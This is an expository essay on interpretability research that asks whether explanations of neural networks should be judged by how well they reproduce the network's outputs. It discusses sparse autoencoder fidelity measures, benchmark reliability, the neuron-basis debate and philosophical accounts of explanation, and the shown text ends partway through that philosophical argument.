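# Should an explanation of a neural network be judged by how well it predicts the network's outputs?

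## What is being judged, and by which standards

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers write the procedure that trains a network but not the method the network learns, so researchers have to work out that method from the trained network. An explanation is a claim about how the network computes its outputs. Explanations can conflict even when each looks valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached mutually inconsistent accounts of the mechanism.

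A common way to choose between rival explanations of a network is to replace part of the network with each explanation and measure how much worse the network's predictions get. Whether that is the right way to judge them depends on what people want an explanation for and what they expect passing the test to show.

### Networks and their explanations

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The input, such as a text, an image or a pair of bits, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by weights (numbers set during training), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

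Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for poor outputs. Language models normally use cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for a token is 0.69 nats if *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 nats if *p* is 0.9. Because the loss summarizes predictive performance in one number, researchers also use it to measure how much removing or replacing part of a network harms its performance.

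Deliberate removal is called ablation. A researcher replaces an activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the computation and observes what changes. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, suit such experiments well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so the activation at any layer is the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution without changing the earlier ones, though later components receive the altered total and their own contributions may change.

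Explanations of a network take several forms. One is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. In the best-known example, a small transformer continues repeated text, so given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. The circuit has two kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. One kind records at each position which token came just before. The other uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier B.

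An explanation can be an algorithm, a procedure that one can state without pointing to particular parts of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. An explanation can also be a dictionary of features, which lists directions in the space of activations, each of which supposedly stands for one concept. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Finally, an explanation can be plain text, such as the statement that a certain neuron responds to the word "blue".

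An explanation can combine these forms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a full explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. An algorithm is hard to check against the network's internals if we don't know where it runs, and a circuit alone shows how components are connected but not what algorithm they carry out.

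### Four standards

Output fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the original network's outputs. The comparison uses either the outputs the explanation predicts or the outputs the network gives with the explanation substituted into it. Researchers mostly measure fidelity by the loss or the share of matching answers.

Causal faithfulness requires that the parts and steps an explanation names match the causes at work in the network. Papers use "faithfulness" both for this standard and for matching the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish "behavioural" faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values given by the explanation to closely match the network's activations at each layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional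 Interpretability* (2026) adopts the distinction and adds that the match may be approximate and always holds relative to some range of inputs.

Human understanding means that people can grasp the explanation and use it, for example to predict what the network will do on inputs they have not seen. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing readers find an explanation. A false explanation can be very plausible. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice often "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

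The last standard is whether the explanation helps someone find misbehaviour, such as deception or a hidden objective that tests of the outputs would miss. Sharkey and colleagues put monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition first in their list of goals for the field. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition includes several standards, so someone who cannot predict a network in general but knows enough about its mechanisms to control it would count as understanding it.

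### Two explanations of one small network

Two explanations of a very small network show how much output fidelity and causal faithfulness can differ. Méloux and colleagues trained such a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR ("exclusive or") perfectly. XOR is the function of two bits *a* and *b* that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

According to explanation A, the network computes P = (*a* OR *b*) and Q = (*a* AND *b*), and then outputs P AND NOT Q. According to explanation B, it computes R = (*a* AND NOT *b*) and S = (NOT *a* AND *b*), and then outputs R OR S.

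| *a* | *b* | A: P | A: Q | A: output | B: R | B: S | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations predict all four outputs correctly, so their output fidelity is perfect, but they disagree about how the network computes them. If A is right, P and Q have the same values for inputs 01 and 10, so they carry no information about which bit was on. If B is right, R and S have different values for those two inputs. The reverse holds for 00 and 11, which differ in A's variables but not in B's. Researchers can test these claims by intervening on the activations, but not by checking more outputs, because these four cover every possible input.

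A surrogate model, one that imitates another model's outputs, can predict those outputs well while relying on inputs the original doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. The linear model could therefore follow COMPAS closely by using race even if COMPAS never uses it.

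### Why prediction needs simplicity beside it

The XOR network perfectly predicts its own outputs, but offering it as an explanation tells nobody anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the complete record of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation". This record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they score it against their list of explanatory virtues. It is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it fails on simplicity because it compresses nothing. It also treats every input separately and yields no new predictions.

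It also passes as a causal account, since every step in it really occurs. Judging explanations by causes instead of outputs therefore does not remove the problem. Rudin makes the point in reverse, arguing that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and then one would need only the explanation.

So every version of the output standard also needs a simplicity requirement, and researchers have added one in different ways. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines measures of error and complexity over a class of candidate models, keeps the candidates whose error on some region of inputs is close to the minimum, and counts only the simple ones as explanations. *ILLC* (2025) has separate scores for mismatch in outputs, mismatch in internal structure, and "cognitive complexity", which rises with the number of intermediate nodes a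 person must inspect. It treats fidelity and simplicity as competing goals and aims for good results on both.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes measuring the quality of an explanation in bits. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself, roughly how many free choices it contains, to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one has the explanation. A lower total is better. For example, ARC considers a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit, for a total of 256. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) and the total to about 107. The full explanation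 is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE. Stating that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

Judged by the same sum, a lookup table, which only lists inputs and outputs, is an acceptable explanation if no alternative has a lower total. This might happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

None of this helps much with the XOR network, because its whole lookup table is four bits long. Simplicity also gives no convincing reason to prefer A to B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that different kinds of simplicity may rank explanations differently. A and B each have three gates if one counts only AND and OR. Counting negations as well makes A simpler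 by one NOT, which is hardly evidence about what the neurons do.

### What a standard is supposed to do

Much of the disagreement about these standards comes from people using them for different purposes. A standard can be a necessary condition, which every acceptable explanation must meet, or a sufficient condition, which makes any explanation that meets it acceptable. It can also be used only to rank explanations, or as the objective to optimise when producing them. Evidence that a standard serves one of these purposes well is seldom evidence about whether it serves the others.

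Most people would reject the claim that the XOR network computes *a* OR *b* because it is wrong for one of the four inputs, when *a* and *b* are both 1. This suggests that predicting outputs is necessary for a good explanation. But in large networks almost every explanation gets some outputs wrong, so the condition needs a tolerance. Rudin is strict, arguing that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the tolerance depend on the purpose, since a safety guarantee calls for more precision than rough steering does. The condition can also apply only to explanations of a whole behaviour. "This neuron computes *a* AND *b*" may be true of the XOR network, but by itself it predicts no output.

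Explanations A and B show that output fidelity is not sufficient for causal faithfulness. It could still be sufficient for someone who only wants a cheaper stand-in for the network. Barez and colleagues, who propose five dimensions of evaluation (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, with recovered loss as one measure of completeness), hold that no single dimension suffices. That denies sufficiency to each of them and says nothing against using any of them to rank. (Circuit researchers also speak of necessity and sufficiency, but about components: a component is necessary if ablating it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated.)

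Ranking explanations is convenient because it needs no threshold, but the top-ranked explanation may still be false. Which explanation wins can also depend on the measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. On one measure, an explanation scores well if the model stays confident when given only the selected words. On another, it scores well if the model's confidence collapses when those words are deleted. Suppose a film review contains two words, either of which is enough for the model to reach its verdict. An explanation that selects one of them does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their proof does not extend to circuits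 or dictionaries of features, but anyone who ranks those must also choose a measure and defend the choice.

When an explanation is trained to score well on a standard, a high score shows mainly that the training worked, so the explanation also needs to pass a test that was not part of the training. The tuned lens, a tool for reading intermediate layers, learns a transformation for each layer that turns its activations into a guess as close as possible to the network's final output. Barez and colleagues caution that the result may resemble the final output while obscuring the steps in between. ARC would like to optimise explanations by gradient descent to minimise total surprise while the network itself is being trained. That target also rewards simplicity, but a good score on it would still need to be backed by a separate test.

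## Measuring how well an explanation reproduces the outputs

Output fidelity is simplest to measure for a sparse autoencoder, because its reconstruction of an activation can replace the original in the network. Researchers have run this test since 2023 and agree on how to do it, but they disagree about what a good score means.

### The substitution test

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call the entries of this list latents. The decoder holds one direction for each latent, multiplies it by the latent's value, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version:

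*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*)),  *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

Here *W*_enc and *W*_dec are tables of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* as small as possible. The network's outputs play no part in that training, so they can serve as a separate test:

1. Run the network on held-out text and record its average cross-entropy loss, L_orig.
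2. Run it on the same text again up to the chosen layer, and take the activation *x* at each token.
3. Compute *x̂* and put it where *x* was.
4. Run the remaining layers with their original weights and record the new loss, L_sub.

The simplest score is the change in cross-entropy, ΔCE = L_sub − L_orig. Gao and colleagues measure it because an autoencoder that reconstructs activations imperfectly may miss the features that matter most for behaviour, and the distance between *x* and *x̂* does not show whether it has.

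ΔCE can miss changes in the probabilities of the wrong tokens. Suppose the intact network gives 0.5 to "blue", which is correct, 0.4 to "grey" and 0.1 to "green", and the network with the reconstruction gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The right token keeps its probability, so ΔCE is zero, although the two networks disagree about everything except the right answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions registers the difference:

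D_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) ln(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*))

*P* is the intact network's distribution, *Q* is the distribution after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens *t*. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. It is the stricter measure, and perhaps too strict, since some of the differences it counts may be noise that nobody wants explained.

### The choice of baseline

A rise in nats is hard to judge on its own, so many researchers turn it into a percentage. They ablate the activation, usually with zeros, record the loss L_ablated, and compute

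loss recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_orig) / (L_ablated − L_orig)

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses zeros as the baseline. A score of 1 means the network predicts as well with the reconstruction as without it, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

Suppose the loss is 2 nats for the intact network, 3 with the reconstruction, and 13 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But a rise from 2 to 3 nats makes a language model much worse, lowering the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token from 13.5% to 5%. The score is high because the zeros baseline is so bad. A program that ignored the text and gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats and score 20%.

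The percentage also depends on the baseline. Replacing the activation with its average usually raises the loss less than replacing it with zeros. If using the average raised the loss to 7 in the example, the same autoencoder would score 80%. The percentage also depends on which part of the network is replaced. Suppose removing one attention layer raises the loss only from 2 to 2.1, and an autoencoder for this layer brings it back to 2.02. This autoencoder also scores 80%, less than the first autoencoder's original 91%, although it raises the loss by only a fiftieth as much.

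These problems don't matter when researchers only want to rank autoencoders made for the same place in the same network. L_orig and L_ablated are then fixed, so loss recovered ranks the autoencoders in the same order as ΔCE does. The problems matter when someone takes 91% to mean that the autoencoder explains 91% of what the network does at that layer. The same caution applies to other uses of loss recovered, such as scoring explanations in causal scrubbing, a method that tests them by intervention.

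### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed another way to interpret the loss, by estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicts equally well. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaced the activations with zeros. But when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

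The conversion uses a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. A common form is

L(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *A* and α are fitted constants. Solving for the compute at each of the two losses gives the fraction that remains:

*C*_sub / *C*_orig = ((L_orig − *E*) / (L_sub − *E*))^(1/α)

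With illustrative values of *E* = 1 and α = 0.15, the substitution that scored 91% raises the network's loss from 2 to 3, which is the loss expected from training with about 1% of the compute.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for this measure. Bushnaq's main point is that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute. On the illustrative curve, the first increase leaves 1% of the compute and the second leaves 41%. Bushnaq also argues that an autoencoder could miss half of a network's features, or even nine tenths, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. He estimated that most autoencoders at the time left between 1% and 10% of the compute, and OpenAI's was the best he knew of. These estimates are for one autoencoder at one layer.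 Tracing a computation through the network requires autoencoders at several layers, and the damage may add up.

The replies in the thread were mostly friendly. Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered against zeros gives "misleadingly big numbers" and suggested also judging autoencoders by whether people can state when each latent is active. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, accepted the problem but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find. The estimate depends heavily on that curve. If the floor *E* in the illustrative curve is 1.7 instead of 1, a rise in loss from 2 to 3 leaves about one part in 18,000 of the compute instead of one part in a hundred. Nanda usually reports ΔCE. He also guessed that autoencoders can be useful even if they lose a lot of effective compute, and he prefers to judge them by what people can do with them.

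Two practical objections remain. Fitting the curve requires the losses of a family of smaller models, which takes a lot of compute unless somebody has already trained them. The results are also hard to compare across sites in the network, because replacing an attention layer's output does much less damage than replacing the whole residual stream. This second objection applies to every measure based on substitution. One could rescale the compute figure by the damage from ablation, as one does with the loss, but that again requires choosing a baseline.

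*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rises in loss that look modest for nine open models, from about 0.08 nats for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. Handling the strongest single direction of variation outside the autoencoder, and adding it back afterwards, reduced the rise in all nine models, with the largest reduction in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. These figures can't be placed directly on a published scaling curve, because the test texts are short (about 70 predictions each) and the models divide text into tokens differently. They therefore don't show that autoencoders have improved greatly on OpenAI's 10%, although some may have.

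Researchers have also made progress on replacing several layers together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. They replaced all four MLP blocks (the blocks that process each token position separately) at once and compared the rise in loss with that from transcoders, small networks trained to imitate what a block computes. Under standard training, their pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They also trained the pieces to withstand ablations chosen by an adversary to do the most harm, which is a stricter requirement than performing well on average.

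### What an average loss conceals

The distance between a reconstruction and the true activation does not determine how much the reconstruction changes the network's outputs. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) cites a finding by Gurnee (2024) that reconstruction errors are "pathological". Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then separately with a random point at the same distance from the original. For autoencoders on the running total between layers, the reconstruction changed the output distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the factor was only 0.9 to 1.7.

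Gurnee tested whether the extra damage arises because the autoencoder's errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and build up, while random errors cancel out. When the substitution was made at a single token, the damage shrank, but the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point. The errors seem to lie in directions that later layers use. The mean describes few of the reconstructions well, because many were no worse than random ones and others were very much worse.

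This supports testing the outputs, since squared distance alone would have missed the problem. It also shows a limit of the usual output test, which can give the same ΔCE of 0.1 whether the missing part is harmless noise spread over all tokens or something the network needs on a few.

Engels and colleagues studied the error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error, and that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Neither would be expected if the error were noise. Autoencoders do worse when trained on the half that isn't linearly predictable, and it seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary would eventually pick up. It also accounts for its share of the rise in loss. So part of what the autoencoder leaves out probably matters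 to the network and may not be a sparse sum of directions, in which case a larger dictionary of the same kind won't capture it.

The features that an autoencoder does find can also change while the loss stays almost the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. In one series with randomly chosen data, a tenfold increase in data raised loss recovered only from 0.972 to 0.977, while a score for avoiding feature absorption fell from 0.892 to 0.809. Feature absorption is a defect in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some instances of that concept.

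### Better fidelity and better features

If autoencoders with higher fidelity also had better features, researchers could rank them by fidelity alone. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, using eight measures. One was the usual trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, meaning how much of the loss an autoencoder recovers with a given number of active latents. Most of the others assess the latents themselves. Sparse probing, for example, measures how well one or a few latents pick out a known concept such as sentiment. RAVEL measures whether changing latents can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

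The Matryoshka autoencoder learns coarse and fine concepts at the same time. At the usual levels of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures but slightly worse than the leading designs on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the loss recovered generally rose for all designs, but absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A researcher who chose by fidelity would have taken the larger dictionary and passed over the Matryoshka design.

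Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is necessary but not sufficient for evaluating autoencoders. An extreme case, which Gao and colleagues also mention, shows why it is not sufficient. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then be a lookup table that reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active latent, which is as sparse as possible.

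The weight of the Matryoshka result depends on how reliable the other measures are, and later work has cast doubt on them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures, including one that Karvonen and colleagues added after publication. Chanin repeated each measurement on the same autoencoder with new random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and built artificial activations from a known list of features to see how many of those features an autoencoder had found.

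Two measures, both of which ablate latents, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as assuming that all doctors are male. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class but not the others. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse. On the artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked an autoencoder whose features exactly matched the true ones below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin advises against using either measure.

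These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka came first. Absorption, a third, was outside the audit. Sparse probing and RAVEL's main score did better in the audit, since both gave nearly the same result when repeated, and sparse probing also agreed fairly well with the true features. Chanin could not check RAVEL on artificial data because it needs a real language model. The evidence that the less faithful design has the better features is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, but some of it remains.

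One strength of reconstruction in the audit was that plain squared error separated the autoencoders more clearly and consistently than any other measure. When Chanin compared four close variants of the Matryoshka design, the top-scoring variant on several of the other measures was different for each of the three training seeds. This reliability is a reason to keep reporting reconstruction, but as Chanin also points out, a measure can consistently distinguish autoencoders and still measure the wrong thing.

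### Neurons get a perfect score

The neurons in an MLP block form a dictionary that needs no training and has higher fidelity than any autoencoder. The block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total. The neurons can therefore be treated as the features and their vectors as the directions. Replacing the block's output with this "reconstruction" changes nothing, because the two are identical, so ΔCE and KL divergence are zero and loss recovered is 100%.

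Taken alone, the score is no more informative than the perfect score a network would get as its own explanation. Researchers used to argue that sparse autoencoders compensate for their lower fidelity by being sparse, since they describe each activation with a few latents. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly in terms of neurons. If neurons are as sparse as autoencoder latents and also reproduce the block exactly, the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity favours neurons, and the case for autoencoders has to be that people can understand their latents but not neurons.

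Many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. For years, the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The essay revisits the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay counts each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. It estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had estimated that about 1.7% of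 neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends, as the essay acknowledges, on how weak an activation still counts and on what we consider a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines could be counted as responding to one thing or several.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap explain some neurons that are hard to interpret from their inputs alone by also looking at what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone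 and Dunlap sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even when we know what each neuron does, we still have to work out how they combine.

*Media Monitor* also reports less favorable views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the running total between layers, where compression is more necessary. If Linsefors is right, researchers can read what each block writes from its neurons but may still need a learned dictionary for the running total.

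The most detailed evidence for neurons comes from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model whose MLP blocks consist of many "experts", only some of which are active for each token. This raised the loss by 2.9%. The test again measures outputs and has the same problem of scale. On the illustrative curve, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2 would correspond to keeping about 70% of the compute.

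A percentage of neurons is also a poor measure of how much a person would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore cleaner by share, but an explanation of what they do on one token is much longer.

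Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. This test is easy because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This 73% is the figure to compare with an autoencoder's. Using the neuron itself gives 100% fidelity but doesn't explain what the neuron does, and replacing it with a description that a person can understand loses some of that fidelity.

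It is also unclear how well such figures generalize beyond the text they were measured on. testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but objects that the results depend on the data. People took up this research largely because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation can have an excellent average score on ordinary text but fail in those rare cases.

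## The argument for judging by prediction, and its premises

The flaws in today's measures of output fidelity don't settle whether researchers should judge explanations by prediction, since better measures might remove those flaws. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A true and complete account of how a network works implies what the network will output.
2. Researchers can check that implication against the network, whereas they have no such check on a reader's sense of understanding.
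3. An account that predicts the outputs badly is therefore false or incomplete.
4. Two accounts that predict equally well and are equally simple are equally good.

Under premises 1 to 3, a true and complete explanation must predict well, but a false one might predict just as well. Only premise 4 makes good prediction and simplicity together sufficient for an explanation to be true and complete, and most of the objections are to that premise.

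### Why a reader's approval is not enough

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Researchers had often conflated the two. Human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, as do comparisons with the reasons people would give for the same answer. A network may reach the right answer for reasons nobody would think of, and an accurate explanation would then look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction about a defendant.

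They also listed assumptions that tests of faithfulness tacitly rely on. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, an explanation that yields decisions different from the model's cannot describe the model's reasoning, which is roughly premise 3. But the assumption also implies that identical predictions mean identical reasoning, which is close to premise 4. Two networks built to follow explanations A and B of XOR would violate this assumption.

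Leo Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that trying to understand networks fully is worthwhile, partly because researchers can measure their progress. Gao says they can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's activations with ones simulated from the explanation and seeing whether performance drops. They can test an explanation of a circuit by causal scrubbing, which means swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference, and again checking whether performance drops.

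Gao concedes that researchers will probably find flaws in both tests. The more pressing problem is that current explanations are nowhere near passing them. Every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to work with weaker ones. Relying on weaker tests also creates a bad incentive, because a result that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an older result that passed a looser one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

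The tests have still become stricter. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also still work under a harsher ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole range of training text rather than only over examples of the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new networks to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers explained an existing network.

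If every method scores zero on the strictest tests, those tests can't rank the methods, but they can still show that all current explanations are false or incomplete, which is what the first three premises require of a test. According to one reply to Gao's post, probably no one could ever pass, because a network takes on much of the detail of the world it learned from, and no person can hold all that detail in mind. Even to fully answer one narrow question, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If the reply is right, we can learn little from a score of zero about how good an explanation is by human standards.

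Gao's tests are also more demanding than premise 2 requires. They alter the inside of the network and then measure the outputs, so an explanation has to predict what an altered network will do. Premise 2 is a good reason to distrust a reader's impression, but it gives no reason to favour outputs over internal values, which are just as easy to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a neural network are exact and repeatable, and that researchers can intervene at any point in it as precisely as they like.

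### Accounts that are partial on purpose

Scientists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false, a practice philosophers of science call idealisation. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), assumes no friction, no air and very small swings. It gives a period of about two seconds for a one-metre pendulum, whatever the weight of the bob. But in this model the pendulum never stops, so the model predicts poorly where a real one will be in an hour. Some philosophers, including Michael Strevens, hold that leaving out friction improves the explanation, because it shows that friction makes almost no difference to the period.

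Explanations of networks can be partial in the same way. If researchers kept only the two kinds of attention head that continue repeated text and ablated everything else, the network would lose most of what it had learned about English and would predict ordinary text very badly. The circuit could still be the right account of how the network continues A B C A B with C.

A defender of idealisation can accept premise 3, which is only that an account with bad predictions is "false or incomplete", but rejects the further step from "incomplete" to "bad". That leaves the more modest requirement that an account specify which behaviour and inputs it covers and predict well within that scope. A good idealisation also comes with an estimate of its error. The pendulum formula is less than 1% off for swings of up to 20 degrees to each side, and physicists can calculate how the error grows beyond that.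 Few circuits come with a comparable estimate, so Rudin's complaint that users cannot tell which cases an explanation gets wrong still applies to them.

If researchers limit the scope of their account to inputs chosen after seeing where it works, the account cannot fail the test. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised a related possibility, that one could cover all the relevant data with small subsets and have a mechanistic explanation for each, but none for the whole. Each explanation could predict perfectly within its subset, and researchers might still not know what in the network determines which one applies.

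### Predicting a thing without explaining it

Premise 4 resembles a view that was once standard in philosophy of science. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. On this view, an explanation has the same form as a prediction and differs mainly in that it comes after the event.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of 11.9 metres. The length of the shadow can be deduced from the height of the pole, and the height from the shadow, using the same law and the same angle. Both deductions are equally accurate and equally simple, but only the first explains anything, because the shadow doesn't make the pole ten metres tall. Similarly, a falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, since a drop in air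 pressure causes both, and holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

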